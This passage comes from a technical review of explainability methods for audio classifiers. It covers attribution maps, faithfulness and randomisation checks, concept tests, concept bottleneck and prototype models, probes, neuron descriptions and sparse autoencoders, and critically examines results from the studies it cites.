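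Filling the gaps with noise avoids perfect silence but adds a new sound, and neither noise nor silence is always better. In the benchmark by Bolaños and colleagues, noise worked better for the drums, and zeros worked better for the three AudioSet tasks. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* compares five kinds of filling and finds that SoundLIME's explanations change with the filling and with the number of altered versions of the recording. An auditor can at least repeat the analysis with two fillings and distrust any peak that appears with only one.

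Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar input. In the ROAR (remove and retrain) test, researchers delete the cells ranked most important from every recording, train a new classifier on the altered recordings and measure the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell faster when they deleted the cells L-MAC ranked highest than when they deleted random ones. This shows that the deleted cells helped to predict the label, but because the new classifier is a different model, it doesn't show that the original classifier used them.

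### When methods disagree

*Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues, 2025) applies four explanation methods to a classifier that distinguishes two regional song variants of Bewick's wren, a small North American bird, with 94.8% accuracy on four-second clips. The paper compares the explanations for one randomly chosen clip of each variant.

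- LIME divided each spectrogram into 100 regions, most of them empty, and hid random combinations 1,000 times. It marked different regions each time the researchers ran it, and sometimes marked empty ones.
- SHAP outlined some relevant parts of the song. To save computing time, the researchers calculated a single mask from 50 spectrograms and applied it to every clip, so it could not explain what was special about any of them.
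- Grad-CAM highlighted notes near the end of the song, but for the Mexican variant it often also marked the reverberation that followed.
- DeepLIFT highlighted much the same notes without the reverberation.

Faruqui and colleagues consider DeepLIFT the easiest for bird experts to interpret and note that people also use the final trills to tell the variants apart. This makes the DeepLIFT maps plausible, but the study did not test whether they are faithful. Because the variants are regional, their recordings may come from places with different reverberation. If the classifier used that reverberation, Grad-CAM's untidy map would be correct. Grad-CAM could also have marked the reverberation because of blur, since the layer it used divides four seconds into only about 60 columns. Cutting off the reverberation, or swapping it between the variants, would show which explanation is right.

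The disagreement extends beyond a few clips. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods across whole datasets, using a fake-speech detector built on the encoder wav2vec 2.0. On ASVspoof 2019, Grad-CAM gave more importance to speech, while DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, gave more to non-speech. Whether an auditor concluded that the detector relied on silence could therefore have depended on which of the two they used.

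To choose between the methods, the researchers replaced the most important moments of each recording with noise and measured how much the EER rose. They then did the same with the least important moments, which should hardly change the EER. They also used PartialSpoof, a collection of recordings in which only some stretches are fake. The fourth method in the table, GATR, is their own. It combines the gradients with the network's attention weights, which determine how much each moment draws on the others.

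| Method | Most important moments replaced (higher is better) | Least important moments replaced (lower is better) | Share of top-ranked moments in fake stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.9 | 7.1 | 0.43 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.2 | 6.7 | 0.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.4 | 10.6 | 0.44 |
| GATR | 14.6 | 2.2 | 0.51 |

The first two columns summarise the EER over replacements of 10% to 90% of the recording. GradientSHAP is best in the first column and worst in the last. Grinberg and colleagues chose GATR because it did best on most of their measures.

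Other figures in the paper imply that fake stretches made up about 41% of the audio, so a random ranking would score about 0.41 in the last column. Only GATR does clearly better. The low scores do not necessarily mean that the maps are wrong, because a detector might recognise a fake stretch by comparing it with the genuine speech around it.

The researchers then used GATR to check some earlier conclusions about what such detectors use. For genuine recordings, non-speech was the most important part in both datasets they examined. For fakes, the quietest speech was the most important part in ASVspoof 2019 but the least important in a collection of recordings from the internet. Patterns that earlier researchers had found by inspecting a limited number of recordings did not hold everywhere.

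The ranking of explanation methods is different again for machine sounds. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) studied a model for detecting faults by sound in 14 types of machine. They divided the spectrogram into five frequency bands, removed one band at a time, and correlated the change in the model's output with the importance each method gave that band. The average correlation was 0.88 for occlusion, 0.54 for Grad-CAM, 0.53 for integrated gradients and 0.40 for SmoothGrad. For individual machines, Grad-CAM's correlation ranged from −0.25 to 0.92.

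Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion, because the test and occlusion both remove part of the input and check how the output changes. Even so, occlusion had the highest correlation for only nine of the 14 machines. They also write in one place that they retrained the model after each removal, and in another that they only reran it. If they retrained it, the reference describes different models from the one the maps explain.

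Scores based on removal can also contradict known event times. For the drum classifier, SHAP ranked first on the faithfulness score but last when judged against the times of the kick drums. Bolaños and colleagues trust the times, and cite work showing that faithfulness scores can favor maps that highlight suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label but help a model use other features. For example, a stretch of plain background noise may let a classifier estimate the noise and subtract it from the target sound. A developer who wants to find the drum would consider it a mistake for the map to highlight that stretch, but an auditor might not, because the classifier did use it.

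### Checks that do not depend on removal

A randomisation check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working backwards. An explanation that describes what the network has learned should degrade as this happens. Paissan and colleagues found that L-MAC's maps lost their focus after several blocks had been randomised, while Grad-CAM's hardly changed. Grad-CAM had still come second in their removal tests, probably because it tends to mark prominent sounds, which are often the target. Failing the check is a good reason not to use a method on that network, though passing it does not prove that an explanation is right.

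An even easier check is to ask for the explanation of a label that does not fit the recording. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* reports that its mask for a cat recording became nearly empty when the text label was unrelated, while the mask from GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, stayed much the same.

In a listening test by Parekh and colleagues, 15 people rated explanations of ten city recordings from 0 to 100. The listeners preferred *Listen to Interpret* to SoundLIME for music, dogs and alert signals, but preferred SoundLIME for machinery impacts. Paissan and colleagues also used 15 listeners, and report average ratings of 64.0 for L-MAC and 50.8 for *Listen to Interpret* on new mixtures of two sounds. With the second training stage, L-MAC averaged up to 67.2.

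Both teams asked how well the explanation matched the part of the recording associated with the label, so a clean extract of the target sound would score well. If a classifier recognised dogs by the hiss of a microphone, a faithful explanation would consist of hiss and get a poor rating, while a clear bark would get a good one. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that understandability is not necessarily related to faithfulness. It is similarly unclear why their explanations for human voices contained traces of other sounds. The interpreter may have separated the voices badly, or the classifier may have used the other sounds.

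### What a correct map leaves open

Even a perfectly faithful map shows only which part of a recording drove the decision, not why. Suppose a classifier detects a voice disorder, and the curve peaks where the patient holds a strained vowel. That part of the recording also contains the clinic's echo, its microphone's response and its ventilation noise. A heat map that includes frequencies is little help, because an echo has mostly the same frequencies as the voice that caused it. To find out whether the classifier relies on the voice or the recording conditions, the auditor has to change one and keep the other fixed, for example by playing the same voices in several rooms and recording them again.

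Hiding time segments is a poor way to detect reliance on constant sounds. The method of Bolaños and colleagues hides roughly 40% of a recording at most. If a classifier can recognise a background hum from the remaining 60%, its output never changes and no segment is identified as important. If it averages the evidence over a ten-second clip, each of the 100 segments contributes 1%, and the importance curve is flat. The software still scales the importances to add up to one, so chance differences can look like peaks. An auditor should check how much the output varied across the altered versions before reading the curve. Hiding frequency bands or separated sources is more likely to reveal a hum.

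Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, tried to detect explanations that are faithful to such a constant artifact. They trained four types of network to recognise sick chickens from farm recordings, after adding high-frequency noise to all the recordings of sick birds. For each recording, they marked the most important cells for every network, and then shifted each network's marks in time by a random amount. Marks on a brief call no longer line up after the shift, while marks on constant noise still do. Their measure is roughly

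false discovery rate = cells on which the networks agree after shifting / cells on which they agree before shifting

A steady noise gives a rate of 1. A call that fills a tenth of the recording gives 0.1³, or 0.001, if all four networks mark it correctly. In the experiment, the rate stayed close to 1 for 81 of 121 recordings with the planted noise and for 19 of 139 without it. The method thus missed a third of the planted artifacts.

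Its assumption that artifacts are constant and symptoms are brief can also fail, because the click of a stopped recording is brief and a sick bird's laboured breathing may last throughout. Agreement between networks does not rule out reliance on the click, because networks trained on the same collection can learn the same shortcut.

The choice of explanation method also affected the result. CoughLIME, which adapts LIME to coughs, had the highest average reliability of four methods, at 0.67. On several recordings of sick birds, it marked brief sounds rather than the planted noise, and those marks scored as reliable. audioLIME had a reliability of only 0.40, although removing what it selected lowered the output by 0.92, compared with 0.15 for CoughLIME.

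Planting a cue is a useful way to test an explanation method before relying on it. The auditor adds a known artifact to the recordings with one label, trains a copy of the classifier on the altered dataset, confirms with an intervention that the copy uses the artifact, and checks whether the method's maps highlight it. The planted cue should resemble the suspected one, because a method that finds coughs may still miss echoes. If the maps miss a planted hum that the copy uses, the absence of a hum from the original classifier's maps is not evidence that the classifier ignores hums.

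## Describing what the model relies on in words and examples

An attribution map explains one decision. To find out how a classifier recognises applause in general, an auditor would have to play the highlighted parts of hundreds of clips and notice what they have in common. Bolaños and colleagues automated this work in 2026 with a pipeline of five steps:

1. Score every 100-millisecond segment of a clip by hiding random segments, as in their 2025 benchmark.
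2. Keep the most important tenth of the clip and set the rest to zero.
3. Have six audio-language models each describe what remains.
4. For each of the six, give a language model the captions of 30 clips per class, and ask it for five concepts that recur in that class but not in the others.
5. Keep a concept if the captions of at least three of the six models led to it or to an equivalent one.

### A test with five pairs of sounds

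To test the pipeline, the researchers trained classifiers that were likely to learn a known shortcut. They chose five target sounds from AudioSet and paired each with a sound that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they made two collections of 500 clips per class, with a tenth held out for testing. In the applause pair, all the applause clips in one collection also contained laughter, while none in the other did. The clips of the other four classes were the same in both collections and contained no laughter.

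The table shows results for the classifiers trained with the accompanying sound. Recall here is the average of the share of target clips that the classifier finds and the share of other clips that it correctly rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Target | Accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
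| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |

The classifier's performance on liquid sounds fell by more than the average did. The clips of the other classes were identical in both tests, so the whole drop in the average comes from the liquid clips, which count for half of the average. The share of liquid clips that the classifier found must have fallen by about 54 percentage points, to 46% at most.

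Bolaños and colleagues conclude from the significant drops that four of the five classifiers learned the shortcut, all except the one for dogs. But the target clips with and without the accompanying sound are different recordings, and one set may be easier. The classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds can be used to check this. For birds, that classifier scored 0.845 on the windy clips and 0.762 on the others, although it had no chance to learn to associate wind with birds. Nearly half of the drop for birds may therefore come from the windy clips being easier. For liquid sounds, it scored 0.829 on both sets, so that shortcut is not in doubt.

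The pipeline clearly named three of the four shortcuts, and none of those names appeared for the classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds. It labelled the fourth, wind, as "continuous sound", though an auditor could still identify it by playing the clips. Only one captioner, Audio Flamingo Next, produced "wind", so the vote discarded it. That captioner alone would have produced all ten expected concepts, but an auditor could not have known this in advance.

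### False concepts and missing words

Some false concepts also passed the vote. Captions from three of the six captioners produced "explosion" for applause, probably because dense clapping resembles a burst of noise, and captions from four produced "sneezing" for the high-pitched sounds of a small dog. Agreement between these captioners is weaker evidence than it seems, because three belong to the Flamingo family and two are versions of Qwen-Omni.

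"Crowd noise", another concept for applause, is harder to judge. AudioSet's labels confirm crowd sounds in 21 of the 30 clips, and Bolaños and colleagues count the concept as an unexpected shortcut their pipeline discovered. But applause usually comes from a crowd, so the highlighted segments would contain crowd noise even if the classifier used only the clapping. An auditor would have to add or remove the crowd noise to find out whether the classifier uses it, and repeat the test for every other suspicious concept on the list.

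The test also covers only five pairs and one classifier design, and the classifier ignored the accompanying sound in just one of those pairs.

A more serious limit is that all five accompanying sounds have everyday names. Captioners learn from descriptions of audio, which probably seldom mention a codec or the make of a microphone. The 25 to 30 milliseconds of near-silence that distinguished fake videos would be even harder to caption. It is shorter than one segment, and because the pipeline sets the rest of the clip to zero, the captioner might receive an almost silent file. For such cues, comparing the loudness and frequency range of the highlighted segments between classes would make more sense.

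### Testing a concept that the auditor chooses

A concept test does not need a caption, because the auditor defines the concept with examples. To test for a codec, for instance, the auditor can use the same recordings with and without it. The test has four steps:

1. Run both sets through the finished network and save the vectors from one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, d.
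3. For each recording, calculate the gradient g, the direction in which a change to the layer's vector would raise the final score fastest.
4. Compare the two directions.

For the last step, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, use the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (d · g) / (|d| × |g|)

Adding more of the concept raises the score if the distance is below 1, lowers it if the distance is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if the distance is 1. If d is (1, 0) and g is (3, 4), the distance is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4.

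Labroo and colleagues tested two programs that grade spoken English. One uses the language model BERT to read only a transcript, and the other also receives the audio through Whisper. In the Whisper grader, a linear classifier identified the speaker's gender from the internal vectors with 85% accuracy, but the distance was 1.02, so gender had almost no influence on the grade.

In the last hidden layer of the BERT grader, the distance for speakers whose first language is Dutch was 0.52. This is not necessarily bias, because human examiners had given the Dutch speakers 0.82 points more on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. The "Dutch" direction therefore probably also points towards better English. Comparing Dutch speakers with others who got the same grade from the examiners would help to separate the effect of first language from that of proficiency.

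Both the accuracies and the distances depend on the size of the layer. The 85% accuracy was measured on the same speakers used to train the linear classifier. There were at most 1,657 of them, and each vector had 2,048 numbers. With more numbers than speakers, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even random ones. The researchers reduced this problem by penalising large weights, but a test on other speakers would be more convincing. Distances also vary more by chance in small layers. The typical cosine between two random directions is 1/√n for vectors of n numbers. That is 0.02 for 2,048 numbers and 0.22 for the 20 in BERT's last hidden layer, so the distance of 1.11 that the researchers found there for gender could easily be due to chance.

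An encoder without an output layer has no final score, so it has no gradient to compare. In *Beyond Genre*, Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) tested four such encoders on music by measuring what percentage of each genre's songs fell on the "female singer" side of the boundary. Half the test songs had female singers, so they expected 50%. They repeated the measurement with 500 concept vectors, each trained on a random quarter of the training songs.

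With the encoder MERT, metal, rock and hip-hop were well below 50%, while electronic music, R&B and soul were above it. Classical music was also far below 50% in MERT but above it in the other three encoders. If the boundary puts 70% of the hip-hop songs by women and 10% of those by men on the female side, the result for hip-hop is the average, 40%. The encoder then places hip-hop closer to male voices, but a genre classifier built on it may or may not use that. The significance tests make the results look more certain than they are, because the 500 vectors come from overlapping samples.

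Gebhardt and colleagues balanced their examples by genre, but warn that a concept vector can still pick up other properties that often occur with the concept. *ConceptCaps* (2026), a dataset for such tests, notes that musical concepts usually lack validated labels, which makes it hard to collect examples that differ in only one concept. Such examples are easier to get for codecs and added noise, because software can produce two versions of a recording that differ only in the codec or the noise.

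### Models that use named concepts

Instead of looking for concepts in a finished network, engineers can build a model that has to use them. A concept bottleneck model works in two stages:

c = g(x), ŷ = f(c)

The first stage, g, turns the recording x into scores c for a few named concepts. The second, f, predicts the label ŷ from those scores alone. A user can change one score and see whether the label changes. *From Speech to Editable Concepts* (2026) applies this to recognizing emotion in speech. A language model predicts an emotion from the transcript and descriptions of pitch, intensity, speaking rate, age and gender.

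*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) studies a bottleneck model for film music. The model first predicts seven properties that musicians had rated, including melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity. It then computes each of eight emotion scores as a weighted sum of these properties, so one can see how much dissonance added to the "tension" score.

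In *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment*, Chen and Hirschberg (2026) further trained an audio-language model on voice recordings that clinicians had rated for qualities such as roughness and breathiness, then had it rate each clip from 1 to 5 on seven concepts. A small classifier predicted the diagnosis from the average and spread of each speaker's ratings. For depression, a second set of concepts, about speaking behaviour, worked better than the clinical set. The two most important were reduced variation in pitch and slow speech, which fit psychiatric descriptions of depressed speech but also appeared in some healthy speakers.

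Training requires concept labels, which are expensive for people to supply. *A Concept-based approach to Voice Disorder Detection* (Ghia et al., 2025) avoids this expense by using a language model to extract the concepts from patients' written histories, then training an audio network to predict them from the voice. But a history can include facts that are not audible, and a network trained to predict such a fact may use any cue that correlates with it.

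### Prototypes that people can play back

A prototype model explains its decisions with examples instead of names. *AudioProtoPNet*, a bird classifier by Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2024), has five prototypes per species, each a vector. Its encoder turns the spectrogram into a grid of vectors, one per region. For each prototype, the software calculates the cosine similarity with every region and keeps the highest value. The species' score is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the five similarities plus a constant. At the start of training, the weights are 1 and the constant is −2, so similarities totaling 3 give a score of 0.73. No weight can be negative, so a closer match never lowers a species' score. To display a prototype, the software finds the training clips that match it best and marks the matching regions, which people can also listen to.

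The researchers examined two of the 9,734 species. For the mountain chickadee, four of the five prototypes each matched a different sound (its whistled song, its gurgling song and the two parts of its "chick-a-dee" call), while the fifth matched a mixture. For the yellow-rumped warbler, two prototypes matched the same song, one matched mostly background noise, and none matched the flight or alarm calls. An ornithologist can tell from this which calls the model will probably miss. But listening to five 5-second examples of each of the model's 48,670 prototypes would take about 338 hours.

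*Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2026) uses a similar design to identify which program produced a synthetic voice. During training, the software repeatedly replaces each prototype with the vector of the most similar region in a training recording of the same class. Each prototype therefore corresponds to a specific part of a recording.

In *A Model You Can Hear*, Loiseau, Bouvier and colleagues (2022) represent each instrument or speaker with a prototype sound. Each prototype is a single spectrum, and small networks adjust its loudness, pitch and frequency range from moment to moment to imitate the recording. The model chooses the class whose prototype gives the closest imitation.

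### The cost in accuracy

The table compares these models with less readable ones on the same task. For Chen and Hirschberg, the comparison is with the best earlier system.

| Source | Task | Measure | Less readable model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoedt and colleagues | Emotion in film music | Correlation with ratings | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Chen and Hirschberg | Depression | Accuracy | 83.9% | 86.2% |
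| Heinrich and colleagues | Bird species | AUC | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Loiseau and colleagues | Instruments | Accuracy | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Loiseau and colleagues | Speakers | Accuracy | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Negroni and colleagues | Speech synthesisers | Accuracy | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Only the music model does worse. Hoedt and colleagues also trained the same seven-number design without the musicians' ratings, and it scored 0.70. About half of the loss therefore comes from reducing each excerpt to seven numbers, and half from making those numbers match the named qualities that the musicians rated. This split is uncertain because the test set had only about 36 excerpts. The gain for depression is also small, equivalent to about three of the 116 speakers.

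The gains may have come from other differences between the models rather than from readability itself. Heinrich and colleagues used the same encoder for both models, but the ordinary output layer received only the average over all regions, while the prototypes could match a single call. The prototype model also had 40 million more trainable parameters.

The instrument model shows more directly how making a model readable can reduce its accuracy. When Loiseau and colleagues trained it only to imitate recordings, it correctly labelled 55.1% of the instruments and 88.8% of the speakers in the validation data. Adding a term to the loss that rewards correct labels raised these figures to 98.9% and 99.9%. That term also rewards the model when prototypes of the wrong classes imitate a recording badly, so the more accurate prototypes are slightly worse representations of a sound.

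### Whether readable models are more robust

Hoedt and colleagues tested whether a model that has to use musical concepts is harder to fool. They altered the test recordings in up to 1,000 small steps, each in the direction that increased the model's error, and kept the change to any input value within 0.001. Such changes would be at least slightly audible. Although the recordings were about 1,600 to 5,000 times as strong as the alterations, an earlier study had found even weaker alterations moderately noticeable.

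Error rose sharply for the black-box models but much less for the bottleneck model. The bottleneck model was about as robust as two black-box models that the researchers had trained on altered recordings, a common defence that takes more computation. Those two models also had nearly the same correlation on unaltered music (0.67 and 0.66).

The narrow design without the musicians' ratings was almost as fragile as the ordinary black box, so the narrow layer alone does not explain the result. The concepts might explain it, but the bottleneck model had also learned from the 5,000 excerpts that the musicians rated, while the black-box models had only the 360 excerpts with emotion ratings. The additional music could have made the bottleneck model more robust regardless of what the ratings described. Training a black-box model on the same 5,000 excerpts for a different task would help separate the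 two explanations. The researchers note that the study covers only one model and one task.

A model that is robust to small changes in a recording may still rely on a shortcut. If a loud hum occurs with only one label, the model could learn to predict that label from the hum, and small changes to the recording would not hide it. The model could then pass a robustness test easily but fail on recordings from a room without the hum.

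### How a name can hide an artifact

A concept's score can contain more information than the concept's name suggests, which researchers call leakage. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does. Suppose rough voices are equally common among patients and healthy people, and a model scores four recordings as follows.

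| Speaker | Truly rough? | Score for "roughness" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes | 0.9 |
| Healthy | Yes | 0.8 |
| Patient | No | 0.2 |
| Healthy | No | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, every roughness label is correct, and true roughness does not help with the diagnosis. A decision tree could still identify both patients from the scores alone. If the extra 0.1 comes from the hiss of the clinic's microphone, the diagnosis depends on the microphone, even though the explanation given is "roughness".

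Rounding the scores to yes or no would solve the problem in this example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some leakage remains even with yes-or-no concepts. The hiss might, for instance, push borderline voices over the threshold, so that the model wrongly labels more patients' voices as rough.

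*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) offers a test for leakage. The test ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values are related to the label, then trains a simple classifier on only the least related ones. If the classifier does better with the predicted values than with the true ones, the predictions are leaking. The test needs true values for every concept, which in voice work have to come from human ratings.

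Chen and Hirschberg tried to prevent leakage by using whole-number ratings from a model that had never been trained on the diagnoses. But averaging a speaker's ratings over many clips produces fractions again, and hiss can still affect such a model's ratings. The model's clinical ratings had an average correlation of 0.13 with clinicians' ratings before the additional training and 0.52 after it, so even the later ratings shared only about 27% of their variation with the clinicians'. Chen and Hirschberg report no such comparison for the speaking-behaviour concepts, which gave the best results for depression.

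They also tested the model on TORGO, the dysarthria collection in which background noise predicts the diagnosis, and it classified 12 of the 15 speakers correctly. If hiss raises the model's ratings for breathiness, some of that success may come from the recording conditions. Adding hiss to clean recordings of healthy voices would show whether it does.

Prototypes have a similar weakness, because a person who hears a gull in the marked region of a clip may not realise that the model matched the surf behind it. For images, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that prototypes often focused on the background, and that pruning did not reliably remove them. Two images can also be similar to a network without looking alike to a person. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier with parts of car photographs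 that had similar vectors, and the classifier still identified bird species with 85% accuracy.

The speech model of Negroni and colleagues had this problem with real data. For 38 of its 44 classes, the main prototype was centred above 3,000 Hz, which the researchers considered consistent with earlier findings that traces of synthesis are strongest at high frequencies. The model was trained only on English, and its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 60.5% when they tested it on 38 other languages. Excluding four classes whose English training recordings all used one speaker's voice raised that accuracy to 89.1%. The model had probably learned to recognise that speaker as well as the synthesis software, although its prototypes were in a plausible frequency range.

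## Examining the units inside the network

Captions, concepts and prototypes reveal only cues that somebody can name or recognise. An auditor with a copy of the network can also examine its internal activity, which must carry any cue that affects the decision, named or not.

### Linear probes

The simplest tool is a linear probe, the same kind of linear classifier that supplies the direction in a concept test. It predicts a property of the recording from the vector h that one layer produces:

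p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

For example, to look for traces of the recording device, the auditor takes recordings that speakers made with two devices, fits the probe's parameters w and b on some of the speakers, and tests the probe on the others. If the probe identifies the device, the layer contains information about the device.

The network may not use this information, because later layers may give it no weight. In the Whisper-based grader of spoken English, for example, the internal vectors revealed the speaker's gender but the grade hardly depended on it.

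A failed probe isn't conclusive either. If two numbers in the vector have the same sign for telephones and opposite signs for headsets, no straight line separates the devices. A linear probe then does no better than chance, even though a later layer could easily compute which device was used.

To test for use, the auditor removes the information and runs the rest of the network. If d is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the altered vector is

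h′ = h − (h · d) d

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along d = (1, 0) gives (0, 4). If this changes the score more than removing a random direction does, the network was probably using something along d. If the score stays the same, the network may still be getting the same information from another direction.

### Describing single neurons

A probe tests only for a property that the auditor has chosen. Neuron description starts from the network instead. Researchers collect the recordings that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what these have in common. Wu, Lin and Weng (2024), in *AND*, automated this for sound:

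1. Run a set of clips through the network and record how strongly each one activates the neuron.
2. Have an audio-language model caption every clip.
3. Have a language model summarise what the captions of the most activating clips share, and do the same for the least activating clips.
4. Delete from the first summary any point that also appears in the second.

The last step removes properties of the whole collection, such as "clear sound" if none of the clips is noisy.

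Each output neuron stands for one class, so its correct name is known. A version of the method that picks names from a fixed list correctly named all 50 output neurons of an Audio Spectrogram Transformer. It correctly named 76% in a fine-tuned version of BEATs, an encoder pretrained on unlabelled audio, and 58% when BEATs was frozen.

Nobody knows the correct labels for neurons in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues first hired online annotators, found their work unsatisfactory, and then rated the summaries for 120 neurons themselves. Their average rating was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

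They also removed all the neurons whose summaries mentioned a certain class. In the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, removing about 2,800 neurons lowered the output for that class by 10.7 on average and the output for other classes by 6.8. Removing 3,000 random neurons lowered both by 13.5. The summaries were therefore related to what the neurons did, but much of the damage was not specific to the class. The effect was more selective in the fine-tuned BEATs, where the output fell by 2.0 for the class and 0.5 for others, and barely selective in the frozen one, where it fell by 0.65 and 0.55.

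Many developers build their classifiers on frozen encoders, which may be harder to describe in general. Wu and colleagues called a neuron uninterpretable if too few of its top clips had captions on a common theme. The share of such neurons fell in the deeper layers of the transformer, which was trained on labels throughout, but stayed about the same across the layers of the frozen BEATs.

Das and Hitzler describe neurons with logical expressions made of measured sound properties instead of captions. They trained small networks on 57 acoustic measurements of three-second segments, one network for music genres and one for instruments, and examined the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer. Their software tagged a segment "loud" if its energy was in the top quarter of the training data and "soft" if it was in the bottom quarter, and tagged other properties the same way. A search program then looked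 for a combination of tags, such as "bright and not rich", that fitted the segments that activated a neuron strongly and excluded those that activated it weakly.

The researchers confirmed an expression if at least half of the new segments that matched it activated the neuron strongly. They confirmed expressions for 9 neurons in the genre network and 10 in the instrument network. After a further statistical test, 7 (21.9%) and 9 (28.1%) remained.

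The confirmation step used only ten segments per neuron. A neuron that responds strongly to 40% of fitting segments would still pass 37% of the time. The networks also received the same measurements that the tags came from, so their neurons were much easier to describe than those in a network that receives a spectrogram.

The best-confirmed genre neuron responded to segments that were "noisy and soft". "Noisy" here means that the waveform crosses zero often, as it does with cymbals and with tape hiss. The genre network was trained on GTZAN, which has distorted excerpts and few artists, so an auditor would want to know whether the neuron responds to cymbals or tape hiss, but the expression does not distinguish between them.

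### Why a neuron may have several jobs

Neurons are hard to describe partly because some respond to unrelated things. In a Mozilla case study of the smallest Whisper model, Sadov found neurons that matched recognisable features of sound but also responded to other features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

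Suppose a layer has four neurons, A to D, and uses a pair for each sound. A and B together mean a bark, C and D a siren, A and C rain, and B and D a hum. Four neurons have six possible pairs, and 768 neurons have 294,528. Viewed alone, neuron A seems to respond to both barks and rain. The scheme fails when too many sounds occur at once, because a bark with a siren activates all four neurons, and so does rain with a hum. It works best when only a few of the possible sounds are present at any moment.

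In late 2026 a dispute began about how common such mixing is in language models. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire published an essay arguing that most neurons have one main job and that researchers had misread them. For example, a neuron in an image network that responded to animal faces and the fronts of cars may simply detect pointed shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found one main job in about 90% of cases, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, in 2023 and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

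Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but notes that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable. The definition would matter a great deal in an audio audit, because a neuron for "hissing sounds" could loosely count as having a single meaning even if it responds to snakes, rain and cheap microphones, which an auditor needs to tell apart.

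### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's vector x as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, so the SAE learns whichever features rebuild the vectors best, whether or not a person can make sense of them.

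In the four-neuron example, a bark feature could be max(0, A + B − 1). It equals 1 for a bark and 0 for a siren, rain or a hum, and the decoder turns it back into activity in A and B. Six such features can rebuild the vector of any single sound. But when a bark and a siren overlap, all six features are active and the rebuilt activity is three times too strong. Sounds often overlap, so this weakness may matter more for audio than for text.

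Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of the encoders in Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, a speech encoder trained on unlabelled audio. Both encoders produce vectors of 768 numbers, which the SAEs expand to 6,144 features, with an average of 50 active at a time. They trained each SAE on almost 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

Some features matched recognisable events such as laughter, whispering, sighs and sneezes, but the researchers found no reliable features for breathing or animal sounds. Two features in HuBERT's eleventh layer became active at the start and end of speech. A fake-speech detector that relies on the length of the opening silence could use features like these.

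### Whether the features recur

An SAE starts from random numbers, so a second training run may produce different features. AudioSAE reports that over 50% of features remain consistent. To measure this, the researchers counted two features as the same if

moments when both are active / moments when either is active > 0.5

Two features that are each active at 100 moments must share at least 67 of them to count as a match. The table shows how many of the 6,144 HuBERT features had a match in an SAE trained from a different random start.

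| Layer | Audiobooks | Everyday sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 447 (7%) | 363 (6%) |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 1,395 (23%) | 1,517 (25%) |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,537 (41%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 2,725 (44%) | 3,390 (55%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 1,826 (30%) | 2,267 (37%) |

The claim holds in three of the fifteen cases, all in the last layers, and is badly wrong for the first layer. The percentages make the results look slightly worse than they are, because they count features that were never active on the test recordings as failures. For Whisper, the researchers compared the finished SAE only with an earlier stage of the same training run, so the comparison does not show whether a new run would produce the same features.

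The early layers are closest to the raw sound, so an auditor might look there first for a microphone's hiss. A feature found there would probably not reappear if a colleague repeated the work.

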